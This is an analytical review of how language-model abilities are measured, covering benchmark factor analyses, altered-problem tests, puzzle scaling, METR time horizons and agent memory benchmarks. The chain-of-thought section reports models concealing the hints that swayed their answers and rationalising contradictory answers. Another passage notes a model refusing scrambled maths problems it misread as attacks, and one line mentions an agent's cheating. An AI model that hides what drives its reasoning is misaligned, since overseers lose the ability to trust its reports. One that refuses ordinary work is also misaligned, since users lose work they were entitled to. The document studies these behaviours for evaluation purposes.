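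To test whether the ratings predict performance, the researchers trained a separate statistical predictor for each model. It estimates the model's chance of success on a question from the question's ratings and a measure of how hard the answer is to guess. They scored these predictors by the probability that a randomly chosen success gets a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing would score 0.5, as would forecasting the model's average score for every question. The predictors scored 0.84 on new questions from familiar tasks, 0.81 on new tasks and 0.75 on whole benchmarks left out of their training. A much larger predictor, a Llama model trained on the text of the questions, did about as well on familiar tasks but scored 0.79 on new tasks, and its score dropped more on new benchmarks than those of the ratings-based predictors.

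This supports the defenders' claim that well-analysed performance can predict later behaviour. The evidence so far covers only text questions and models no newer than early 2025, and the question set has few good questions at level 5 or above. It also doesn't show how a model answers the questions, because the ratings describe only the questions themselves.

### How many abilities do language models have?

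ADeLe's developers chose their 18 scales in advance. Other researchers have tried to discover the number of abilities from the scores themselves, often with a *latent-factor model*:

*x* = *Lf* + *e*

In the model *x* = *Lf* + *e*, *x* lists one system's scores on *p* benchmarks, measured from the average of all the systems. *f* lists the system's values on *k* hidden *factors*, where *k* is smaller than *p*. *L* is a table of *loadings*, with a row for each benchmark and a column for each factor, that shows how much each score rises with each factor. *e* covers random error and the quirks of individual benchmarks. If a benchmark has loadings of 0.8 and 0.1 on two factors, and a system's values on them are 1 and −1, its expected score is 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 units above average.

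Researchers observe only *x* and infer the factors from correlations, so benchmarks whose scores rise and fall together across systems load heavily on the same factor.

These analyses have produced different results. In 2023 Ryan Burnell and colleagues found three factors in the scores of 29 language models. In 2024 David Ilić and Gilles Gignac reported that one general factor accounted for about two thirds of the variation among 591 models. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* used principal component analysis, a similar technique without the error term *e*. It found one large component, a second of borderline significance, and others no bigger than noise would produce. The second component, named after Anthropic's Claude models, combines strength at agentic tasks with weakness at vision and apparently mathematics. Epoch AI also found a median correlation of 0.68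 between benchmarks from different categories, not far below the 0.79 within a category, and cites this agreement as a reason for a single index.

The ADeLe Team objects that these methods can detect only abilities on which the tested models differ. If every model in a sample can do arithmetic, or none can, arithmetic won't appear as a factor. The number of factors can therefore change when companies release new models, even if the old ones stay the same. The team adds that the benchmarks were too few and too similar, and that Epoch used mostly tests of reasoning and mathematics.

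This is a strong objection to treating any such count as a fact about language models in general. The team's weaker argument is that models' uneven performance is inconsistent with their having only one to three abilities. A correlation of 0.68 means that a model's rank on one benchmark accounts for less than half of the variation in its rank on another, so performance can still be quite uneven. The figure of 18 is not a discovery about models either. The ADeLe Team says that the initial choice of abilities matters little if researchers then build and test predictions from it.

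Kearns (2025) argues in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that the general factor mostly stands in for a model's size, which is a design choice rather than an ability. A standard factor analysis of 4,395 models on 19 tasks produced one factor that accounted for 72% of the variation the tasks shared. Scores on this factor rose with the number of parameters in a model.

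Kearns's alternative lets size influence the factors directly and converts the scores so that they follow a logistic curve, as in item response theory. Three substantial factors then appear, accounting for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variation. The smallest is strongest in tasks that involve several steps and a changing situation, such as tracking shuffled objects.

The number of large factors depended on how Kearns expressed the scores. When Kearns converted them but left size out of the model, the general factor still split into nearly the same three factors, with shares of 41%, 37% and 14%.

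Kearns also tested whether the new factors predict performance on a task left out of the analysis. Their average error was 1.16, compared with 1.47 for a method that uses principal components, but the difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.637). About 70% of the difference came from one task, "Temporal sequences". Kearns's method may still be better, but this test doesn't establish that it measures abilities more accurately.

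A general factor could appear in every analysis without corresponding to anything inside a model. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, points out that in psychology "general intelligence" describes correlations between abilities. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that such correlations can arise without any general ability. Suppose models differ in 100 unrelated skills, and each benchmark score is the sum of 68 of them picked at random. Any two benchmarks then share about 46 skills, so their scores correlate at about 46/68, or 0.68, the same as Epoch's median. A factor analysis would produce one dominant factor, although nothing inside any of the models corresponds to it.

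A factor summarises how scores vary together across a group of systems, so it isn't a component of any one system. In a test of 50 identical copies of a model, the general factor would disappear because the copies don't differ in ability, even though each copy would still have all the model's skills.

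## Controlled experiments on reasoning

Correlations across many models reveal little about how any one of them solves a problem. A tester can learn more about a single system by changing a problem and checking whether the answer changes as it should. Suppose a system correctly answers $12 to "Ana buys 3 pens at $4 each. How much does she pay?" If it memorised the answer, it will still give $12 when the price rises to $5. If it gives $15, it may just be multiplying any numbers in the question. The tester can then add that Ana's brother is 9, which should not affect the answer, or that she has a $2 voucher, which should reduce it by $2. Each change tests for a particular shortcut but does not rule out others.

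A tester can also ask the system for the rule behind its answer. This can reveal a correct answer based on the wrong rule, or a correct rule that the system applied badly. It works only if the system states the rule it actually used.

### Changing the numbers in school problems

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) applied this method to GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics. They turned 100 of its problems into templates in which the names and numbers could be changed, then generated 50 versions of each. They gave the resulting 50 tests of 100 questions to 25 models.

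Most models scored higher on the original problems than on the typical new test, although the difference was negligible for GPT-4o and Llama3-8B. The original questions may have leaked into the models' training data. Changing the names in the problems affected scores less than changing the numbers.

Scores also varied between the 50 tests. The best and worst differed by more than 12 points for one model and about 15 for another, which the researchers took as a sign of fragile reasoning. But chance alone can produce gaps this large. If a model has an 80% chance on each of 100 independent questions, the standard deviation of its score is

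√(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.04

or 4 points, and the best and worst of 50 such tests typically differ by about 18. Desi Ivanova and colleagues raised this objection in 2025.

The results of a further experiment are harder to explain by chance. The researchers added remarks that sounded relevant but didn't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 190, but o1-mini and Llama3-8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and got 185. Accuracy fell for every model, by more than 65% for Phi-3-mini. Showing the models eight solved versions of the same problem without the distracting remark helped some a great deal but did not help others. Mirzadeh and colleagues hypothesised that the models imitate solution steps from their training data instead of reasoning logically.

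The models may also have learned, as children do, that every number in a school problem usually matters. In a French study from around 1980, researchers told 97 primary-school pupils that a ship carried 26 sheep and 10 goats, then asked how old the captain was. Seventy-six calculated an answer.

Adults can also fail a problem after a change that doesn't affect its logic. In a task devised by the psychologist Peter Wason, people see four cards showing E, K, 4 and 7, and a rule that any card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. They must choose the cards that could prove the rule false, which are E and 7. Few people choose correctly. About three quarters did when Richard Griggs and James Cox replaced the letters and numbers with drinks and ages, and made the rule a minimum age for drinking beer.

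A reliable drop in score after a harmless change shows that the system's method on those problems depends on an irrelevant feature, so its original score is a poor guide to problems in which that feature differs. The drop doesn't prove that the system can't reason, since these results show such drops in people too.

### Newer models on altered problems

Distracting remarks no longer mislead many newer models. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) applies seven kinds of change, each at several strengths, to the same 100 problems. Only GPT-4o-mini collapsed when the problems contained distracting context, and the stronger models mostly coped with changes to format and wording. Apple's templates are public, so developers may have trained newer models on similar distractions. Even if they did, the earlier failure was not a permanent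 limit of language models.

Robustness also depends on how a system uses its model. *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026) compares methods of solving GSM-Symbolic problems and finds that writing and running a program is the least robust. If the model misinterprets the problem, the computer runs the faulty program as written, whereas a model working in ordinary language may still detect the mistake.

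*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026) reports that frontier models also lost accuracy on altered versions of harder problems, taken from an AI mathematics competition. The changes include new names, typing errors and irrelevant information. Some versions leave out a necessary premise, so the correct response is that the problem has no solution.

*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) changed the text of problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME exams but not the mathematics. It used 13 reversible transformations, such as spelling each word backwards or writing the problem up and down the columns of a grid, and almost every prompt explained the transformation. Accuracy fell by an average of 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. It fell by 47% for Qwen3-30B and 53% for Nemotron-7B, two models that anyone can download.

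Claude Opus 4.6's score fell by 52%, mainly because it refused to answer. The researchers suspect that its safety filters misclassified the scrambled text as an attack, so the low score is no evidence that it can't do the mathematics.

Golikov and colleagues think the downloadable models' reasoning depends too much on standard formatting. But splitting words into letters greatly changes the input to a model that receives words as tokens, so the model may fail to decode the problem and never attempt the mathematics. The researchers also marked an answer wrong if it reached 32,000 tokens, and decoding uses some of those tokens.

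To remove the decoding step, the researchers put several ordinary problems in one prompt and scored only the last. All five downloadable models became less accurate as the number of earlier problems grew. They attribute this to the transformer's attention mechanism, which they say cannot fully ignore earlier work. But the commercial models lost less accuracy, so training may also explain the difference.

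### The puzzles in *The Illusion of Thinking*

A tester can also make a problem larger while keeping its rules the same. Parshin Shojaee, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple did this with four puzzles in *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025). In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks between pegs, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. In River Crossing, pairs of people must cross in a small boat under rules about who may be left with whom. The other two puzzles involve swapping checkers and rearranging blocks.

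On small puzzles, ordinary models matched or outperformed versions trained to write long chains of thought. The reasoning versions did better on medium-sized puzzles, but accuracy collapsed for both on large ones. Near the point of collapse, the reasoning models began to write less, even though they hadn't reached their output limit. Giving them the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi didn't help. The researchers concluded that the models lacked problem-solving abilities that generalise to larger puzzles.

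Even a model that almost always makes the right move will fail once the puzzle is large enough. The shortest solution for *n* disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, and an answer counted as correct only if every move was legal and the moves solved the puzzle. The table below assumes that each move takes ten tokens to write and has a 0.1% chance of being wrong.

| Disks | Moves | Tokens needed | Chance of no mistakes |
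|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 2% |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | 0.03% |

Alex Lawsen replied within days in a paper that listed the model Claude Opus as co-author and that he later described as partly a joke. He pointed out that the largest solutions would not fit within the models' output limit, and that the models sometimes wrote that they were stopping to save space. Models could write a program that solves the Tower of Hanoi when he asked for one. He also noted that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs if the boat holds three people. The Apple team had used such puzzles and marked the models wrong for not solving them.

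The objection to the River Crossing puzzles is decisive. In July 2025 Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues reran the experiment with only solvable versions, and models succeeded with more than 100 pairs. The output limit explains less of the failure on Tower of Hanoi. At ten tokens per move, a 12-disk solution would fit within the 64,000-token limit, but accuracy had collapsed by about ten disks. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues still found failures at around eight disks when they asked for only a few moves at a time. Writing the program doesn't show that a model can carry out the steps either, because textbooks print the program and the model could recall it.

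It still holds that reasoning models from early 2025 made mistakes in long procedures before they ran out of space. Accumulated small errors can explain much of this, but not all. The Apple team reported that one model made about 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi but failed after about four in a River Crossing puzzle that needs only 11 moves. They suggested that River Crossing puzzles of that size were rare in the training data. *Robustness of Neurosymbolic Reasoners on First-Order Logic Problems* (2025) offers a similar explanation for failures on complex problems generally.

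### Checking the rule in ConceptARC

Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) checked the rules behind correct answers, which none of the experiments above did. Their paper, *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, used ConceptARC, a simpler variant of Chollet's ARC grid puzzles with 480 tasks built around 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "above and below".

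The researchers tested OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. Each model received the grids either as images or as text that used a number from 0 to 9 for each colour. It had to give both the answer grid and the rule behind it. The human answers came from an earlier study, in which people saw images and got 73% of the grids right.

Team members then sorted the rules by hand. An "intended" rule used the concept the puzzle's designers had in mind. An "unintended" rule fitted all the examples in some other way, and an "incorrect" rule did not fit them. In one puzzle, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini's rule was to sort the objects by size, break ties by the number that stood for their colour, and remove the first two. This fitted the examples, but the numbers were only labels, and the rule produced the wrong grid in the test.

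The table below shows the percentage of all tasks on which each model produced a correct grid, and the percentage on which it produced an intended rule, when it could also run Python code. The percentages for intended rules include tasks on which the grid was wrong.

| Model | Text: correct grid | Text: intended rule | Images: correct grid | Images: intended rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 76 | 57 | 29 | 40 |
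| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60 | 46 | 6 | 24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55 | 57 | 7 | 14 |

When tasks were presented as text, accuracy overstated how often o3 and Gemini found the intended concept, because about 27% of their correct grids came with an unintended or incorrect rule. With images, accuracy understated how often each of the three models found it. The models often misread the size of a grid or put an object slightly out of place, so they could find the right rule but draw the wrong answer.

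Claude doesn't fit the pattern for text. It found the intended rule as often as o3, although o3's accuracy was more than 20 points higher. Claude lost some marks for formatting. Without Python, its accuracy with text rises from 60% to 73% if grids with extra brackets or the wrong separators count as correct.

The comparison with people is uncertain, partly because the researchers couldn't classify the rules that people gave with 19% of their correct grids. Only about 7% of the correct grids came with a rule known to be unintended or incorrect. People therefore gave both a correct grid and an intended rule in 54% to 68% of attempts, depending on how many of the unclassified rules were intended, compared with 55% for o3 with text. People also saw images while the models received numbers, and Beger and colleagues acknowledge that people might use number shortcuts too if they saw the same text.

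Classifying rules takes judgement. When four people independently sorted 192 rules, pairs of them agreed about 85% of the time. In a smaller sample of puzzles, each model gave the same kind of rule in all three runs on only about 55% of the puzzles, so a single rule doesn't show that a model has a fixed strategy.

In a preliminary test on the original ARC puzzles, the researchers replaced the ten numbers with symbols such as "!" and "?". GPT-5.2's accuracy over two runs fell from 77% and 81% to 63% and 67%. This suggests that the model's performance depended partly on familiarity with the numbers, though the drop may also reflect differences in how the symbols divide into tokens. The model still solved most of the puzzles with the symbols, so number shortcuts can't explain all of its success.

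A model can still reach an unintended rule by reasoning, because a few examples usually fit more than one rule. The results are evidence about whether models form the same abstractions as people, which many readers take ARC scores to show, but weaker evidence about whether models reason at all. Testers can find out whether a shortcut matters in practice by adding grids on which the shortcut and the intended rule give different answers.

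### Chains of thought as evidence

The models stated their ConceptARC rules as part of their answers, so a model could have worked out the grid in one way and described another. Beger and colleagues found that the stated rule matched the grid in more than 90% of the cases they examined. A match is good evidence that the model used the stated rule when that rule predicts an unusual mistake, as Gemini's did, but weaker evidence when several rules would give the same grid.

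The same problem arises with a *chain of thought*, the text that a reasoning model writes before it answers. This text is *faithful* if it reflects the computation that led to the answer. It can be part of that computation, since a model can use it to store intermediate results. Golikov and colleagues cite two 2026 studies, one by Alexander von Recum and colleagues and one by Ashwath Vaithinathan Aravindan and Mayank Kejriwal, which found that inserting errors or other changes into chains of thought could derail the model. The written steps therefore influence the answer, but they may leave out other influences.

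Researchers at Anthropic tested for such omissions in 2025. They asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one of the options. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the chain of thought mentioned the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. In the other cases, a reader would see an argument for the answer but not the hint that had prompted it.

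Iván Arcuschin and colleagues found unfaithful reasoning in 2025 without planting any hints. They asked models pairs of questions, such as whether one river is longer than another and whether the second is longer than the first. Some models answered yes to both and wrote a plausible argument each time. The researchers estimated that this rationalisation affected 13% of question pairs for GPT-4o-mini and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it wrote out its reasoning.

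How much a chain of thought reveals also depends on the task. A model can follow a hint like "the answer is C" without writing anything down. If the hint is a code that takes many steps to crack, the model may need to write out the steps to use it. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2025 that in such cases the chain of thought almost always showed that the model had used the hint. A chain of thought is therefore better evidence about a long calculation that the model couldn't do without writing it out than about why it chose one of two easy answers.

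### Centaur and LAPITHS

A tester can also keep the task the same and change the system. Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) did this in *TAMING THE CENTAUR(S) WITH LAPITHS* to challenge claims about Centaur, the language model trained on people's choices in psychology experiments. Binz and colleagues had presented Centaur as a candidate for a unified theory of cognition. The critics call it an "ascription fallacy" to infer humanlike mechanisms from humanlike outputs. If ordinary language models can predict people's choices about as well as Centaur does, its predictions are poor evidence that it works like a mind.

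In the *two-step task*, a participant chooses one of two rockets, each of which flies to its usual planet 70% of the time and to the other planet 30% of the time. The participant then chooses one of two aliens there, who may hand over treasure. Someone who finds treasure after a rare flight should usually switch rockets, because the other rocket is more likely to reach that planet. Someone who repeats whatever choice led to treasure will choose the same rocket again. People use a mixture of the two strategies.

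Binz and colleagues had already made one controlled change, replacing the rockets with magic carpets. Centaur still predicted people's choices better than competing models, so its advantage did not depend on the original story.

Da Pelo and colleagues took five general-purpose models that had not been trained on the psychology experiments and gave them a tool that retrieved information about the task's rewards. They scored each model by the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the choice the person made. Lower scores are better, and guessing between two options scores log 2 (about 0.69). Centaur scored 0.51, which corresponds to a typical probability of 60%. The five models with the tool scored between 0.54 and 0.58, and a conventional psychological model of the task scored 0.61.

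This is weaker support for their argument than it appears. When the researchers removed the current trial's reward from the retrieved information, the scores of two of the systems rose to 0.67 and 0.69, close to guessing. People choose before they know that reward, so the systems may have done well by using information the participants lacked. The researchers also estimated *p* by asking each question 150 times at a setting that normally makes a model give its most likely answer. Variation between those answers may not reflect the model's probabilities, whereas Centaur's score was calculated directly from its probabilities.

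They also rated Centaur's overall "cognitive plausibility" from 0 to 1, giving half the weight to its mechanism and a quarter each to its range of abilities and its match with human performance:

0.5 × 0.17 + 0.25 × 0.37 + 0.25 × 0.96 = 0.42

The low score for mechanism rests on debatable judgements. Centaur gets no credit for learning from each reward because its weights stay fixed, but a model can adjust its choices to rewards listed in its prompt. It also gets no credit for planning with the flight probabilities because it has no explicit representation of them. The network may still represent them in some other form, which researchers could check by examining its internals.

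Other critics of Centaur ran a more informative experiment by removing the instructions. A system that still predicts people's usual choices without them must be relying on something else.

### How quickly reasoning benchmarks saturate

A benchmark is *saturated* when scores are so high that it no longer separates the best models. *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* examined 52 benchmarks that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had used to report their models' abilities. By late 2025, at least one of the three companies had reached 80% on 27 of them. Fifteen of the other 25 dated from 2025, eight dated from 2024, and two were older tests on video. The companies tended to stop using a benchmark once their models did well on it.

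The survey could not establish whether scores rose because models reasoned better or because test questions had leaked into their training data. Controlled changes to the questions can help to answer this. If a model scores 95% on an old benchmark and 94% on new questions of the same kind and difficulty, memorised answers can't explain much of its score. If it scores only 70% on the new ones, they may explain a good deal.

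The altered tests become less informative with age too. Once researchers publish a set of distracting remarks, developers can train models to ignore remarks of that kind. To learn how a model handles an unfamiliar change, a tester has to keep the altered questions private or write them after the model's training has ended.

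## Tests of temporal reasoning and persistence

A system can calculate dates correctly but fail at a job that takes a person all day. It can also finish the job and have no record of it the next morning. Researchers test these abilities by asking questions about time, setting long tasks, or setting tasks that depend on something the system learned in an earlier session. People often treat a good score on one of these tests as evidence of the other abilities.

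### Questions about time

*A Temporal Reasoning Benchmarking Framework for LRMs* builds its problems from the *interval algebra* that the computer scientist James Allen published in 1983. Any two events stand in exactly one of 13 relations, such as "before", "overlaps" or "during". The framework invents a consistent set of events, states some of the relations between them, and asks a yes-or-no question about a relation that follows from the others. Its difficulty score is

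*D* = *n*^1.75 × *w*

where *n* is the number of events and *w* is the average weight of the stated relations. "Equals" has a weight of 0.8, "before" 1 and "overlaps" 2. With 16 events and an average weight of 1.45, *D* is 128 × 1.45, or about 186, which is close to the benchmark's hardest level.

The models also had to list their steps, and a program checked each step against the facts. The framework's term for a correct answer with at least one invalid step is "spurious guessing". At the hardest level, a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters scored 51.5% on answers alone but gave valid steps for only 20.5% of the questions.

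Random guessing is a less convincing explanation for Claude Sonnet 4.6. At the same level, it answered 75.5% of the questions correctly with valid steps, and another 22% correctly with an invalid step. If it had reached the 22% by guessing "yes" or "no" at random, about as many other guesses would have been wrong, but only 2.5% of its responses fell outside these two groups. It may have worked out the answer first and made a mistake when it listed the steps. Or it may have guessed "no", which is the right answer to 12 of the framework's 13 possible questions about each pair of events.

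The framework also cut off every response at 8,192 tokens. At the hardest level, DeepSeek-R1 reached this limit on 74 of 200 questions. Of its other 126 responses, 121 had the right answer and valid steps. Its score of 60.5% therefore reflects the length of its working more than its grasp of intervals.

The paper's claim that "base architecture" is a critical factor depends on models that DeepSeek made by training existing ones on R1's output. The 8-billion-parameter Llama version averaged about 29% across the six difficulty levels, while the 7-billion-parameter Qwen version averaged 17%. The Llama version was built from a general-purpose model, but the Qwen version was built from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model designed for texts of about 4,000 tokens. Harder problems take more tokens to work through, so the Qwen version may have scored lower because of its earlier training rather than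 its architecture.

The Llama model's gap to the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model shrank from 21 points to 5 as the problems got harder, but by then both models were failing most of them, which left less room for a gap. The Llama model's score was 69% of the Qwen model's at the easiest level and 76% of it at the hardest, a much smaller change. Researchers would have to train different architectures on the same data to find out what the architecture contributes.

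*Keeping Time vs. Understanding Time* examined whether benchmarks about time test the same ability, using Test of Time and TRAM. Both benchmarks have one part labelled or classified as arithmetic and another as semantic. The researchers trained six models, with 3 to 12 billion parameters, on one part at a time and then tested them on all four.

On average, the models improved by 6.8 to 23.1 percentage points on the part they had trained on. Their scores on the part of the other benchmark with the same label changed by between −3.2 and +1.1 points. Training on TRAM's arithmetic raised scores on TRAM's semantic questions by 11.1 points, but mostly because both parts require a letter as the answer and the models had learned to format it correctly.

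The researchers also used the ADeLe scales to rate what the questions demand. Despite the names of the two parts, Test of Time's semantic part had 679 questions with substantial quantitative demands, while its arithmetic part had 41. When the researchers trained the models on difficult quantitative and logical problems unrelated to time, their quantitative and logical abilities improved, but their accuracy on questions about time stayed the same. Training on questions about time mainly improved the models' scores for knowledge and comprehension. The researchers conclude that the benchmarks largely reward models for remembering how time typically works, for example that a lunch break lasts an hour rather than a week.

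This is good evidence against the labels but weaker evidence about whether the models can reason about time, because brief training may teach a model the patterns of one dataset without changing its more general ability. In a separate trial, a 32-billion-parameter model trained on TRAM's arithmetic gained 3.7 points on Test of Time's arithmetic.

A system's forecasting ability can also differ from its other abilities. *TemporalBench* (Weng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tests systems on real series of measurements, with questions about past patterns, future patterns and the effect of a coming event. On retail sales, a single language model got 64% of the questions about the past right and 52% of those about the future, but only 14% when it also had to take an event into account. On energy data, accuracy rose from 21% without an event to 36% with one. Weng and colleagues added the events to both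 datasets and simulated their effects, so a model could also lose marks by expecting a different effect from the one they chose.

### What METR's time horizon measures

METR's *time horizon* is the best-known measure of how long a task AI agents can complete. METR gives agents a set of tasks, mostly in software, that take skilled people anywhere from a few seconds to many hours. It times people doing the tasks where it can and estimates the rest. It then fits a curve for each agent:

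P(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

Here *t* is the time a person needs to complete the task, P is the agent's chance of success, and β sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. At *t* = *h* the chance is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The curve comes from item response theory, with the logarithm of human working time as the measure of difficulty.

METR warns that a five-hour horizon doesn't mean an agent can work for five hours. The agent might finish a five-hour task in 20 minutes, or go wrong within the first two minutes. METR also scores each attempt separately, so the horizon doesn't show whether the agent would remember anything about the task the next day.

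METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) reported 50% horizons of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, 214 minutes for GPT-5 and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, though a correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. METR later estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. It considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Its June figures for GPT-5.6 Sol depended on how it scored cheating.

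The rise in horizons is strong evidence that agents can complete tasks they would have failed two years earlier. It is weaker evidence that they stay coherent for longer, because a model can also raise its horizon by doing the same work in fewer steps.

### Compounding errors and half-lives

Long tasks, like the larger Tower of Hanoi puzzles, give a system more chances to fail. If a task has *n* steps, each step succeeds with probability *p*, and any failure ruins the task, then the chance of success is *p*ⁿ. With *p* = 0.99 and 100 steps, the chance is about 0.37.

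Agents can often repair their mistakes, which greatly improves their chance of completing a long task. If an agent makes a mistake on 1% of steps but catches and fixes nine out of ten, only 0.1% of steps leave a lasting error. Its chance of completing 100 steps is then 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 0.90. A long task can therefore provide evidence about error correction that a set of short questions would miss.

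The philosopher Toby Ord applied this reasoning to METR's data in *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). He suggested that an agent may have a constant chance of failing in each minute that a person would need for the task. Its success rate would then fall like the radioactivity of a decaying substance:

S(*t*) = 2^(−*t*/*h*)

Each extra *h* minutes of task length halves the chance of success, so *h* is the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon is *h* × log₂(1/0.8), or about 0.32*h*, and the 99% horizon is only about a seventieth of *h*. A customer who needs high reliability can therefore use the agent only for tasks much shorter than its 50% horizon.

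Claude Opus 4.5 didn't fit this pattern. METR's first estimate, published in December 2025, put its 50% horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes and its 80% horizon at 27 minutes, so the ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon was about 0.09 instead of 0.32. With a constant failure rate and the same 50% horizon, its 80% horizon would have been 93 minutes, and it would have completed about 94% of 27-minute tasks rather than 80%.

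Some of the gap may be measurement error. METR's 95% confidence interval for the 50% horizon ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, because the test had too few long tasks for a precise estimate. If the 50% horizon were at the low end of that interval, a 27-minute 80% horizon would give a ratio of about 0.25, much closer to Ord's prediction.

METR's own account was that the curve was unusually flat because Opus 4.5 did relatively well on the longer tasks. One way to get a flat curve is to mix tasks of different kinds. Suppose that an agent has a half-life of 30 minutes on 40% of tasks and 18 hours on the other 60%, and that both groups include tasks of every length. With *t* in minutes, its overall success rate is

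S(*t*) = 0.4 × 2^(−*t*/30) + 0.6 × 2^(−*t*/1080)

This gives an 80% horizon of about 28 minutes and a 50% horizon of about 4 hours 46 minutes, very close to METR's figures, although the failure rate is constant within each group. The agent would fail some short tasks and complete some long ones because it was better at some kinds of task than others.

A flat curve could also mean that the agent becomes less likely to fail as a task goes on, for example because early mistakes are the ones it can't undo. Readers can't tell this apart from a mixture of tasks using METR's success rates. A tester could look through the records of failed attempts to find where each one went irreversibly wrong. If the agent does become less likely to fail, those points should cluster near the start, even among tasks of the same kind and length.

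### ARC-AGI-3 and its harnesses

Long tasks require a system to keep track of what it has already tried. This is especially important in ARC-AGI-3 because nobody tells players the rules of its games. A player who presses a button and sees a wall move has to remember this later in the game. The score depends on how many actions a system takes compared with people, so repeating failed experiments lowers it.

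Scores on the benchmark rose quickly in 2026. When it was released in March, the best frontier model was Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 0.50% according to the ARC Prize Foundation's revised figures. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% in July. On 3 September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the foundation's Standard harness, which is meant for comparing models from different companies, and 99.9% on the foundation's Provider Adapter harness, which uses features that OpenAI designed to manage the model's context.

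The model was the same in both tests, so the 37-point difference comes from the harness. The harness determines which earlier actions, observations and notes go back into the model's input. Memory of a game is therefore a property of the whole system, and 99.9% is a score for Astra together with the adapter.

The adapter could have helped the model without working out the rules of the games itself. To estimate how much the model contributes, a tester could run an older model with the same kind of context management. To test whether memory explains the difference, the tester could delete the harness's record of earlier actions and leave the rest unchanged. If Astra's score stayed near 99.9%, some other feature of the adapter would have to explain the gain.

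### What resets hide

Even after a long game, the system usually starts the next test from scratch. *Robots That Last* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) argues that such resets hide much of what matters about a robot. To keep a kitchen tidy for a month, a robot needs to know which drawer sticks at night and where people tend to leave things. It doesn't need that knowledge to follow a thirty-step instruction in a freshly arranged kitchen.

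Resets hide both the value of memory and the harm it can do. If someone moves the cups, a robot with an old map may keep going to the wrong cupboard, while one without a map has to look. A reset can also undo the consequences of a mistake and hide the work of the person who puts everything back. He, Zhou and colleagues therefore want researchers to report how many minutes of human help a robot needs, how often it repeats a failure after recovering from it, and how often it acts on outdated information.

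One proposed test runs for 72 hours in a mock flat or office. Objects move on the second day, and later people no longer want an action they used to welcome. A robot with no memory should do badly at predicting routines, and one that never updates its memory should do badly after the changes. This is only a design, so it doesn't yet show how much resets distort the ranking of real robots.

Researchers also have a good reason to reset a system between tasks. If a robot starts 100 tasks from the same state, they can treat the results as 100 roughly independent trials. If it does the tasks in one continuous run, an early mistake may affect every later task, so the results are closer to a single trial. A useful test of persistence has to let the system carry information forward while keeping everything else comparable.

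### The same agent with and without its memory

Xue, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *PAST-Bench*, do this by running each agent twice. Their benchmark has 26 scenarios made up of 204 short episodes. In an early episode, a user might state a preference, teach a procedure or correct an old rule. A later episode starts with an empty context and requires the agent to use that information without a reminder. In one condition the agent can read the memories, skills and files left by earlier episodes, and in the other it can't. The prompts, tools and scoring stay the same. The gain from retained state is

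Δ = *S*(with retained state) − *S*(without it)

where *S* is the average score, from 0 to 1. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in a harness called Hermes scored 0.71 with its retained state and 0.50 without it. All seven models that the researchers tested in Hermes gained from it, by between 0.13 and 0.24.

Even without memory, the agents scored around 0.5, or about half the marks. Someone who saw only the 0.71 might credit all of it to memory.

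Xue and colleagues then kept the model fixed and changed the harness. The table shows the gains for MiniMax-M2.7. The last column is a score from 0 to 1 for how well the logs match the intended route, in which the agent saves, retrieves and then uses the information.

| Harness | Gain on remembering facts | Gain on updating facts | Overall gain | Evidence of intended route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
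| Hermes | +0.26 | +0.12 | +0.13 | 0.64 |
| nanobot | +0.06 | +0.37 | +0.13 | 0.57 |
| ZeroClaw | +0.29 | +0.15 | +0.12 | 0.55 |
| Agent-Zero | −0.27 | −0.13 | −0.08 | 0.39 |

Retained state helped MiniMax-M2.7 in three of these harnesses and hurt it in Agent-Zero, so whether the model benefits from experience depends on the software around it. Hermes and nanobot had the same overall gain, Hermes because it was better at remembering facts and nanobot because it was better at replacing old ones.

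The gain can also be misleading. When the researchers added a rule to Hermes that made it check its memory before answering, its score with memory fell from 0.66 to 0.55. The gain still rose, from 0.13 to 0.17, because the score without memory fell further, from about 0.53 to 0.38. Anyone comparing harnesses needs to see both scores as well as the difference.

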